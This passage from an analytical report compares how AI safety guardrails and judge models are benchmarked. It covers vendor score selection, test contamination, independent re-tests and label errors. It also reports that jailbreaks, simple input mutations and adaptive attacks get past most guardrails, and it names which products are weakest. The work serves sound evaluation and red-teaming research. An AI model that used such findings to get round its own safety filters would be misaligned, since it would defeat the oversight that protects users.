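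Anthropic's figures for its own filters are easier to interpret. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa's summary, the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic was still testing its own product, but readers can weigh the protection against the increase in refusals.

### What F1 hides

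Two guardrails can have the same F1 score but make very different errors. On a balanced test, a filter that catches 98% of attacks and flags 22% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 89. So does one that catches 82% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless prompts. A bank that wants to stop every attack and a shop that must avoid annoying customers should choose different filters, but they can't tell from F1 which one to choose.

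False alarms can also look rare when a test set contains few harmless prompts that sound harmful. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured F1 on the usual public sets, then counted false alarms on two sets of such prompts, PHTest and the hardest thousand prompts of OR-Bench.

| Guardrail | F1 on English prompts | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
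| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (4B) | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (1.7B) | 88.0 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The first two models differ by one point of F1, but Alibaba's flags more than ten times as many OR-Bench prompts as Exstill's. A buyer who saw only the F1 column would pick Alibaba's. But Exstill chose these tests, and they suit its product. The 82% rate comes from a thousand deliberately awkward prompts, so it isn't the rate to expect on ordinary traffic.

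Both the Polyglot and the Qwen models can answer "controversial", and Manohararajah and Thangarasa also do not state how they treated that answer when they counted false alarms. If they counted it as a flag, Qwen3Guard's looser mode would do better than it does in the table.

### Qwen3Guard's two modes

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both strict mode, which flags "controversial" text, and loose mode, but its averages use the better of the two scores on each test set. On seven sets of English prompts, the largest model averages 90.0 this way, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard. It averages 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, so a customer who uses only one mode gets a lower average than PolyGuard's. The method makes little difference for English responses, where the model averages 83.9 with the better scores and 83.6 in strict mode alone, both well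 above the best rival's 79.9.

For an experiment in the same report, the Qwen team trained a version of the 4B model without the third label. Its F1 scores on the seven English prompt sets average 85.8. At the same stage of development, the model with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. Taking the better mode on each set gives an average of 89.4. On these tests, then, the label improved the average only because the team could choose a mode for each set after seeing the scores.

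The team can reasonably defend averaging the better score from each test set, because public test sets disagree about what counts as harmful. Aegis has strict labels, and the 8B model scores 91.4 on it in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. OpenAI's moderation set has permissive labels, and the model scores 68.8 on it in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A customer who knows its policy can pick the mode that fits, so the average of the better scores estimates the performance such customers would get. That estimate would be sound if the team had matched modes to policies before looking at the results.

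Other makers treat Qwen3Guard's two modes in different ways, which changes its rank in their tables. Exstill uses the better mode on each test set, both for Qwen3Guard and for its own models, while Llama Guard 4 has only one score per set. Shieldstral's comparison averages the two modes, according to *HaloGuard 2.0*. Wang and Li list the modes as separate products, drop one of the seven English prompt sets, and report that OpenGuardrails leads with 87.1, against 83.9 and 84.3 for the two modes. The Qwen team's own method would give Qwen3Guard 88.3 on the same six sets, putting it first.

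One test set also accounts for most of the lead that Wang and Li report for OpenGuardrails on English responses. OpenGuardrails averages 88.5 over four sets, eight points above the best Qwen model in a single mode. On SafeRLHF, it scores 95.4, while the other models score between 42.5 and 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, the lead is about two points. The 25-point gap to the next model on that set could come from a real difference in design or from a closer match between the training data and the test, and a buyer would want to know which before relying on the average.

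### Scores for rival products

The scores that makers report for rival guardrails are even harder to trust than the scores they report for their own. In the Qwen report, Google's ShieldGemma 9B has an F1 of 62.4 on responses from the BeaverTails data and 86.3 on XSTest. In the test by Suleymanov and colleagues, the same model scores 23 and 15 on samples of 180 items from those datasets, well below the smaller ShieldGemma 2B. A different threshold, prompt format or sample could explain the gap, but someone who read only one of the papers would not know there was one. CourtGuard leads the best conventional guardrail in that test by about one point, which is less than a change of setup can apparently shift a rival's score.

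Oblakov and colleagues concede that a competitor's low score may reflect their setup as well as the competitor's model. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, they measured 86 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which matches the Qwen report. They measured 82 for OpenGuardrails, where Wang and Li had reported 90.1. The disagreement is a good reason to repeat the test, but it does not prove Wang and Li wrong, because Oblakov and colleagues are competitors too.

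HoloAegis is a rare case of a maker correcting such figures in public. It flags text by comparing it with stored examples of safe and unsafe language. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared HoloAegis with rival guardrails using averages from other papers, which were not comparable because each paper used its own test items and settings. In September 2026 they replaced those averages with new runs of two rivals on the same test sets. They also withdrew a table of results by subject because it contained numbers "without traceable experimental records", re-measured other comparisons that lacked records, and retracted a mathematical bound. They stopped calling the method "zero-shot" because it had used labelled data from each benchmark.

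The new results are less flattering in places. HoloAegis ties with WildGuard, a 7B model, on ToxicChat (AUROC 0.96 for both) and beats it on HarmBench (0.99 to 0.79). It loses 0.62 to 0.98 on XSTest, which tests whether a filter can tell harmless prompts from similar-looking harmful ones. Li and colleagues have released their code and 4,090 raw scores from the rival models, so others can check the comparison. Readers of the first version could not tell from the printed numbers which ones had no supporting records.

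### Test items in the training data

Readers also cannot see whether a guardrail's training data contains test items, a problem called contamination. After training their own model, Oblakov and colleagues checked nearly all their test sets against the 736,803 texts in the training corpus for exact matches and heavy overlap in word sequences. They found overlap in at least 27.1% of the items in a Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts, 10.0% of a set of jailbreaks and 3.2% of ToxicChat. They had screened the training data against Aegis beforehand, but with a lenient rule, because a stricter one removed too many useful harmless examples in Russian.

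The model's most impressive result was 99.9% recall on the Russian injection set, where it missed four of 4,417 attacks. Removing the overlapping items barely changes this figure because there were so few misses, but Oblakov and colleagues still advise against treating it as an independent estimate. On the jailbreak set, recall falls from 80.6% to 78.4% when they remove the contaminated category. The English injection set is a translation of the same attacks as the Russian one. Its measured overlap is only 0.07%, but the audit cannot detect translated items, so this does not show that its content was new to the model.

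The company had reserved 156 Russian dialogues before development and tested the finished model on them once. The model caught 91% of the attacks, but it also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on the two sets of replies used during development. The reserved replies are mostly role-play, which may explain part of the difference. A sample of 71 gives an imprecise estimate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 45%. Without the reserved set, the company would have had no evidence of how badly the model could do on unfamiliar replies.

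The choice of test sets also affected the ranking. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of 35 across 19 groups of tests, but its makers had written three of those groups and used them during development. It ranked fifth across the 16 public groups. Oblakov and colleagues report both rankings.

### Innocent explanations

Some of these gaps have causes other than a wish to look good. There is no test that all makers run, and even those that use the same dataset may test differently. *HaloGuard 2.0* and Shieldstral's makers both used PolyGuardPrompts, but *HaloGuard 2.0* reports results on 29,053 responses and Shieldstral's makers report theirs on 29,240 samples. A small company may also lack the money or access to run a dozen commercial rivals, so it copies published figures. Copying them weakens the comparison but does not make it dishonest.

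Makers also disagree about what a guardrail should block. ShieldGemma 2B did worse than chance on HarmBench in the HoloAegis test, with an AUROC of 0.34. Li and colleagues point out that Google's categories do not cover some of the harms in that set, such as copyright violations and phishing. *GuardSet-X* (2025) found that guardrail performance varies widely between risk categories. A maker that tests mainly the categories its customers care about will therefore get a different ranking from one that tests all of them, and either choice can be reasonable.

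The third explanation is secrecy. HiveTraceLab released its model but not the training data, its own test sets or the evaluation code, so nobody outside can repeat the audit. To compare their filter with two that Anthropic and Alibaba had built for their own systems, Ant Group's researchers had to make their own versions of those two (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). The result depends on how closely the copies match the originals.

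These reasons justify omitting a comparison better than they justify omitting an error rate. A maker can state its own threshold and false-positive rate without a rival's cooperation and without revealing how the product works. Lakera could hardly publish its customers' prompts, but it could state how many customers it measured, the range of their false-positive rates and the share of attacks the filter caught at the same settings.

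## What independent re-tests of guardrails found

Makers test their guardrails on different prompts and at different settings, so buyers can rarely rank the products from the makers' figures. Several research groups, most of which sell no guardrail, have therefore each tested many products under a single procedure. Their results largely agree on which guardrails are strong and which are weak, but can differ by more than 40 percentage points on how much harmful text a particular guardrail catches.

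### A drop from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guardrails on the same 1,445 prompts. Young took 1,300 from public collections, including jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, and wrote the other 145 for the study. Young works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The paper lists no funder, and its acknowledgement of computing support has a placeholder instead of the institution's name.

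Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell much less, from 56.2% on the public prompts to 49.7% on the new ones. Young suggests that the high public scores may come from contamination, but acknowledges that the gap could have other causes. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by their performance on new prompts.

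One of those causes is the mix of prompts. Letting a harmless prompt through counts as a success when accuracy is measured, and 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that flags few prompts will therefore look much better on the public set. Recall on each set can be calculated from Young's totals. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It was right on 49 new prompts, at most ten of which were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful new ones. The rest of the 767 were public prompts.

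| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught roughly one in five harmful prompts in both test sets, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly the whole drop. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, because its recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, fell by at least 53 points.

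Chance cannot explain a drop that large either, because Young puts the margin of error on the new prompts at about 8 points. At the other end of the ranking, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B got 72 new prompts right and Llama Guard 3 1B got 74, a difference within that margin. Granite's small gap between the two sets does not show that it works well, because random guessing would produce no gap. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged a third of the harmless ones.

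### Contamination or harder prompts?

Contamination does happen. For example, Oblakov and colleagues flag NVIDIA's Nemotron guard for leakage on the Aegis 2.0 test set. But Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in ways besides being newer. Most do not state a harmful purpose, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack that seemed likely to work.

Some of the prompts that Young counts as harmful also look innocent. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks for a refund after the return period because the customer's grandmother had died. Each such prompt that a guardrail lets through counts as a miss. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guardrail's maker or a customer might well have labelled such prompts differently.

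Qwen3Guard may also have scored lower because of how the software sorted its answers. Young's account of the sorting does not mention Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". If that label did not count as a detection, Qwen3Guard's score would have fallen most on the borderline prompts.

Separating contamination from difficulty requires prompts that are new but plainly harmful. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) come close to this in *BELLS-O*. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models that they asked to classify text. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail maker, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Their main set has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, with borderline cases left out. They took 420 of the harmful prompts from public datasets, wrote 300 themselves and generated 380 with an AI model.

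In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Even if it had memorised every public prompt, so that all 56 of its misses were among the 680 new ones, it would still have caught about 92% of the new prompts. In loose mode it caught 82.3% overall and, by the same reasoning, at least 71% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard can therefore recognise harmful prompts it has not seen before when the harm is obvious. The difficulty and labelling of Young's prompts are thus a better explanation for most of the gap than memorisation, although contamination may have raised the public score.

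Independent testers can also bias a test by accident. In the first run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the rest. They had used an uncensored Mistral model to generate the synthetic prompts, and they concluded that the Mistral classifier was detecting traces of that model's style. After they had another model reword those prompts, the Mistral classifier's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

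### Commercial products

Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh also had to leave out some proprietary tools. They found 13 security tools on the market in August 2024, nine of them proprietary, but could test only seven of the 13 because many makers of proprietary tools did not take part. Only four of the nine proprietary tools offered a free trial.

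The researchers used their own test set of 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious, and the public deepset collection of prompt injections. The table gives results for four of the tools and for ChatGPT-3.5, which they asked to do the same task for comparison.

| Product | Recall, own set | False-positive rate, own set | Recall, deepset | False-positive rate, deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 5.7% | 71% | 0.7% |
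| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% | 6.6% | 39% | 0% |
| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30% | 8.2% | 44% | 7.2% |
| LLM Guard | 60% | 12.3% | 41% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 94% | 43.8% | 95% | 43.1% |

The three commercial products all did better on the public set. Palit and Woods suggest that its attacks are simpler and that makers may have trained their products on it, the same two competing explanations as in Young's study. Their results also show that accuracy is a poor measure when most of the prompts are attacks. A filter that flagged all 500 prompts would have been right 75.8% of the time, more often than any of the seven tools. ChatGPT-3.5 had the best accuracy, 84.8%, but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless prompts.

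These products date from the summer of 2024 and have changed since, so the figures are a poor guide to what a customer would buy now. The false-positive rates are also rough because they are based on only 121 harmless prompts, so Lakera Guard's 5.7% amounts to seven false alarms.

Waibl and colleagues report newer results for Lakera Guard at its default settings. On ordinary prompts, it caught 89.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones. On prompt injections, it caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%, while the open detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. On jailbreaks, Lakera Guard had the highest recall of any system, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. A customer who wants to stop every attempt at manipulation, whatever the underlying request, would not count all of those flags as errors,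 but this defense applies less well to the 20.3% of harmless ordinary prompts it flagged.

These results support Check Point's warning about the default level. They do not contradict Lakera's much lower advertised rate, which applies only after tuning. A company that uses the default settings should expect a rate closer to the independent figures.

A guardrail also slows the application down, and Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of jailbreak guardrails that most evaluations overlook this. Along with recall and false positives, their framework measures the extra delay (response time with the guardrail minus response time without it) and the extra memory the guardrail needs. In the Edinburgh test, Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt, while the open-source tool Rebuff took 29 seconds. Rebuff also had the highest recall of the seven tools, 84%, so it would have ranked first in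 a table that reported only recall.

### Results by subject

A single overall score can hide a guardrail's weak subjects. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Their dataset, also known as GuardSet-X, is unrelated to the PolyGuard guardrail. They used AI models to write harmful examples that break rules in more than 150 published policies, and harmless examples on the same topics. Most of the researchers work at universities, but two are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company whose products are not among the 19.

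Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 3.4% of the harmful examples based on the EU's data-protection law. The detection rate of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails ranged from 27.1% on examples based on the EU AI Act to 79.7% on cybersecurity examples. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance examples. Some of these figures reflect a product's scope more than its quality. For example, its maker may never have meant it to look for financial crime.

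The main results table gives F1 and recall for each domain but not the false-positive rate, which matters a great deal in some rows. On legal examples, Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall, 86.6%, with an F1 score of 62.2, while Granite Guardian 3B has a recall of 74.3% and an F1 score of 80.2. These figures imply precision of about 49% for Llama Guard 2 and 87% for Granite Guardian. If half the examples are harmless, as the dataset's design suggests, Llama Guard 2 flagged nearly everything, including roughly 92% of the harmless examples, while Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 11% of them.

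Kang and colleagues also found that newer versions in a series cover more kinds of risk but sometimes do worse on common ones. On the legal examples, Llama Guard's recall went from 86.6% in version 2 to 49.2% in the 8B model of version 3 and 65.8% in version 4. The fall between versions 2 and 3 is not necessarily a loss, given what version 2 was flagging, but it shows that a figure for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

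Performance also depends on which text the guardrail reads. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may contain harmful detail even if the model then refuses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guardrails on prompts, reasoning and answers. WildGuard had an F1 of 86.4 on prompts and 59.6 on reasoning, while Qwen3Guard-8B went from 88.4 to 75.7. Three AI models set the labels by majority vote, and one of them comes from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3Guard. This may have helped Qwen3Guard, but PolyGuard's 8B model still scored highest on prompts, with 91.2.

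### Deliberate evasion

*On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 15 guardrails and reports that simple changes to the input can defeat most of them. One very small change succeeded 44.5% of the time on average. The Centre is a public research body, so it has no product to promote. The average doesn't show which guardrails a buyer should avoid, but it does show that recall on unaltered prompts overstates a guardrail's protection against someone trying to evade it.

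*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many defences with reported attack success rates near zero had much higher rates under adaptive testing, in which the tester tailors attacks to each defence. Most recall figures from re-tests come from fixed lists of prompts, so they too probably overstate how well guardrails would detect a determined attacker's prompts.

### A test on customers' traffic

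Almost all of these studies used prompts that researchers wrote or collected from public sources. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead took most of its test prompts from live customer traffic. It is not an independent test, because Sangfor, the Chinese security company that operates the guardrail, ran the study itself.

Sangfor put the guardrail into service on 30 March 2026 and then looked for threats it was missing. The study covers six: three new ways of disguising requests and three kinds of harmful content the guardrail had not been trained to recognise. For each threat, the team generated about 4,000 training examples, retrained the guardrail and tested it on separate prompts from the traffic. After six rounds, the guardrail had an F1 of at least 96 on all six threats.

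Sangfor's model did much better than its rivals, but the comparison favours it because Sangfor chose the threats and trained the model to handle them. Only one rival, an adaptive system, had a chance to learn from the same material. The final version of Sangfor's model has a large lead only on the threats the company chose. On six public benchmarks, it did about as well overall as Qwen3Guard-8B, ahead on some and behind on others.

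The rivals' scores are still useful because they show how a guardrail performs on traffic it was not built for. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 between 78 and 93 on the three kinds of disguised request. On the three new kinds of content, it had 63 for help with gambling, 55 for misinformation that could cause physical harm and 21 for misinformation about territorial claims. It did better on unfamiliar wording than on unfamiliar definitions of harm. That fits the explanation that many of the failures in Young's results come from prompts whose harmfulness is open to dispute.

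Ming and colleagues also disclose an unfavorable result for their own product. On one of the six threats, the version Sangfor deployed in March caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, for an F1 score of 84.

### Where the re-tests agree

Several guardrails appear in more than one of these studies. The table's last column gives each guardrail's lowest and highest recall across subjects. A dash means that the researchers did not test the guardrail or that the version is uncertain.

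| Guardrail | Young, recall | Waibl and colleagues, recall | Wu and colleagues, F1 on prompts | Kang and colleagues, recall by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82% | 95% | 88 | — |
| WildGuard 7B | 78% | 93% | 86 | 50–90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77% | 93% | — | — |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 45% | 88% | — | — |
| Llama Guard 4 | — | 70% | 67 | 3–76% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | — | 73 | 8–70% |
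| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 18% | 49 | 0–40% |

Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian do well in every re-test that includes them, while ShieldGemma 2B does poorly. That difference is large enough for a buyer to rely on. The ranking within the top group is much less certain, because the gaps are small and change from study to study.

The levels are even less certain. An F1 of 73 requires a recall of at least 58%, so Llama Guard 3 8B must have caught a far larger share of harmful prompts in the test by Wu and colleagues than the 22% it caught in Young's. The studies used different prompts, and the researchers also ran the guardrails differently. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard is the clearest example. Young reports that it replied conversationally instead of giving a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and calls this a new kind of failure. Waibl and colleagues used each guardrail's own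 input format and got a verdict from the same version of Nemotron on all 1,400 prompts. Young's instructions to the model may therefore have caused much of the problem. In the same study, changing only the instructions moved ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%.

### Makers' figures beside re-tests

The most direct way to check a maker's claim is for someone else to test the same version on the same test set. Such comparisons are rare, and the makers' reports and re-tests described so far provide only four.

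| Guardrail | Test set | Maker's F1 | F1 in the re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Aegis | 91.4 strict, 76.0 loose | 88.5 | Ming and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 strict, 81.3 loose | 68.3 | Ming and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Aegis 2.0 prompts | 86 | 86 | Oblakov and colleagues |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | Aegis 2.0 prompts | 90.1 | 82 | Oblakov and colleagues |

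Alibaba's figures hold up well. Ming and colleagues do not state which mode they used, but it was probably strict, because their result on the OpenAI set is within a point of Alibaba's strict score and 13 points below its loose score. Their Aegis result is about three points below Alibaba's. Only the OpenGuardrails figure falls well short. Competitors, who had no reason to be generous, did the re-testing in all four cases.

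These matches do not rule out selective reporting or contamination. Alibaba's scores on the individual test sets can be accurate even though its published average uses the higher-scoring mode on each set. A guardrail that had memorised the test prompts would also score just as well when re-tested on them.

Independent researchers have good reason to write new prompts, but results on them cannot confirm or refute a maker's figure for an old test set. To check that figure and also measure performance on new prompts, a tester would have to run the same guardrail, at the same settings, on the maker's test set and on new prompts of similar difficulty. If the guardrail matched the maker's figure on the old set but scored much lower on the new prompts, contamination would explain the drop far more convincingly than it explains Young's 57-point gap.

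## How much a safety score depends on prompts, labels and judges

Two testers can run the same guardrail with equal care, hide nothing and still report different scores, because reasonable people disagree about which items are unsafe. Suppose a user asks an AI model to translate a hateful pamphlet, and the model translates it faithfully. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, a Chinese test of AI answers and of the tools that grade them, would count the answer as unsafe because it reproduces the harmful meaning, but another tester could call it ordinary translation.

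The choice of prompts, labels or judge can change a safety score by more than the difference between two products. A maker that tries several label definitions and publishes only the most favorable result has reported selectively, but outsiders see only one defensible method.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much such choices matter. They took five public safety benchmarks, all with harm categories based on AI companies' usage policies, and split each into a prompt set and a scorer. The scorer is the judge model, instructions and cut-off that turn an AI response into a verdict of safe or unsafe. They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were standard chat models, three were versions with the refusals removed, and six were popular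 models with further training, some of it in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that answer, so the scorers' disagreements cannot come from differences in the answers.

The table shows what happened to the answers to one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some degree | 97% |
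| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying against policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the unsafe rate varied when they kept the prompts fixed and swapped the scorers, then did the reverse. Swapping scorers gave a median standard deviation of 0.155, and swapping prompts gave 0.099. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. They call this result suggestive because it covers so few models. For a buyer, the size of the two effects matters more than which is larger, since even the smaller one typically shifts the unsafe rate by about ten percentage points.

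The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least from one prompt set to another. The scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had selected for toxic wording, and least about answers to StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific, checkable information.

The rankings were stable at the top and bottom but varied in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. One finance model's rank varied across nine places. These rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which labeled nearly everything unsafe. The independent re-tests of guardrails also differed mainly in how they ranked products of similar strength.

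Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but only 0.29 on privacy. One cause was that scorers treated answers to questions such as how data breaches expose private information differently. Some penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised an answer only if it gave steps that a reader could follow.

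### From models to guardrails

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested models, not guardrails, so their percentages do not carry over to guardrails. But a guardrail's score also depends on the scorer, most directly when its maker reports an attack success rate. Suppose a guardrail lets through 30% of the exchanges in a test like ForbiddenQuestions, and those exchanges are typical of the rest. Two makers could then publish different attack success rates for the same product: 29% (0.30 × 0.97) under that benchmark's own scorer, and about 4% (0.30 × 0.12) under JailbreakBench's.

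Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on judgment, because the tester compares the guardrail's verdicts with existing labels, which a person or model assigned under some policy. As in Young's test, a "miss" may therefore reflect a disagreement about what is harmful. The problem may be worse for filters on prompts than for filters on answers, since the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public test sets differ more in how they label prompts.

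The test sets cover different subjects. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven of them into one format and kept their original labels. In one set the unsafe items are immoral actions, in another toxic statements about a group of people, and in a third harmful or jailbreaking prompts. Several purpose-built guardrails missed more harmful items when the risks were not covered by their documentation.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

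The wording of a judge's instructions can change a safety score even when the prompts, the answers and the judge model stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used each version to grade six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

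Most of that range came from rephrasing alone. Two versions of the judge prompt with the same structure and the same kind of opening gave results 20 points apart. One described the judge as an expert in AI safety assessment, and the other as a seasoned content safety specialist. Again, the safest and least safe models kept their ranks, while models in the middle changed order.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. On copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between versions of the instructions, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. A guardrail test about weapons or cybercrime may therefore be much steadier than the headline range suggests. Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was right. Anyone who tried all twelve could report either 13% or 37% for DeepSeek V3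 and describe the instructions they used as reasonable.

Changing the policy may have less effect than one would expect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judge models, three of them built for safety work, written definitions of unsafe content that differed from the usual one. The judges mostly applied the usual definition anyway. Publishing a policy therefore does not show that the judge applied it.

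### Judges checked against people

The makers of judge models usually validate them against human verdicts and report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study led from the Technical University of Munich, repeated the comparison on answers that models gave under attack, which are often garbled or evasive, unlike the answers normally used for validation. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and tested four judges, two of which, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are also guardrails. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. Depending on the attack, one judge's AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

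To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated judge, from StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the cases where judges are most likely to err. The result therefore does not mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use.

Of the 6,642 answers that the judge flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. A stricter human standard is an unlikely explanation, because the labellers counted even partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. The researchers correct an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people rated harmful. After this correction, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison came last. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back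 harmful answers that the judge missed.

A judge's false alarms can make a guardrail look more valuable than it is. Suppose a judge flags 80% of an unprotected model's answers as harmful, but only 22% of those flags are correct. A guardrail then blocks 90% of the flagged exchanges, at the same rate for harmful and harmless ones. Its maker can report that harmful answers fell from 80% to 8%. If the judge missed no harmful answers, the true share fell from about 18% to 2%. Both are 90% reductions, but the first makes the model look much more dangerous and the guardrail much more valuable.

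Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

### Wrong labels and a perfect guardrail

Human labels contain errors too. When the Munich researchers reviewed 90 of the labels they had bought from an outside service, they agreed with 95% of them. Even a 5% error rate limits what a test can measure.

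Take a test with 1,000 truly harmful and 1,000 truly harmless prompts, and suppose that 5% of each group carry the wrong label. A perfect guardrail flags exactly the 1,000 harmful prompts. Fifty of these have the label "harmless" and count as false alarms, and 50 harmless prompts with the label "harmful" count as misses. The guardrail's measured accuracy and recall are both 95%, and its false-positive rate is 5%. In general, if a guardrail's true accuracy is *a* and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong independently of its mistakes,

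measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

which is 1 − e for a perfect guardrail.

A guardrail can score above 95% on this test only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes. One that scores 98% must agree with at least 60 of the 100 wrong labels. That could happen if its maker trained it on data labelled by the same people, even if that data included none of the test items.

Wrong labels distort a comparison most at a low false-positive rate. To bring the perfect guardrail's measured rate down from 5% to 1%, the tester has to raise the threshold until it flags only 10 of the 50 harmful prompts labelled harmless. If those prompts have the same distribution of scores as the other harmful ones, the guardrail also misses four fifths of the others, and measured recall falls to 19%. Wrongly labelled prompts are probably more borderline than most, so the real loss would be smaller. Still, a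 recall figure at a 1% false-positive rate means little unless somebody has checked that the flagged prompts labelled harmless really are harmless.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label error rates of 6% to 21% in existing language datasets, so assuming 5% is not pessimistic, though these were not guardrail tests. For guardrails, Suleymanov and colleagues used CourtGuard to look for labels that contradict a written safety policy. In one dataset, the answers labelled "safe" included one that recommended cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes and one that agreed to write fake news to cause panic. These examples show that errors exist but not how common they are. CourtGuard is also the researchers' own system, and its score improves if its disagreements with the labels are counted as label errors.

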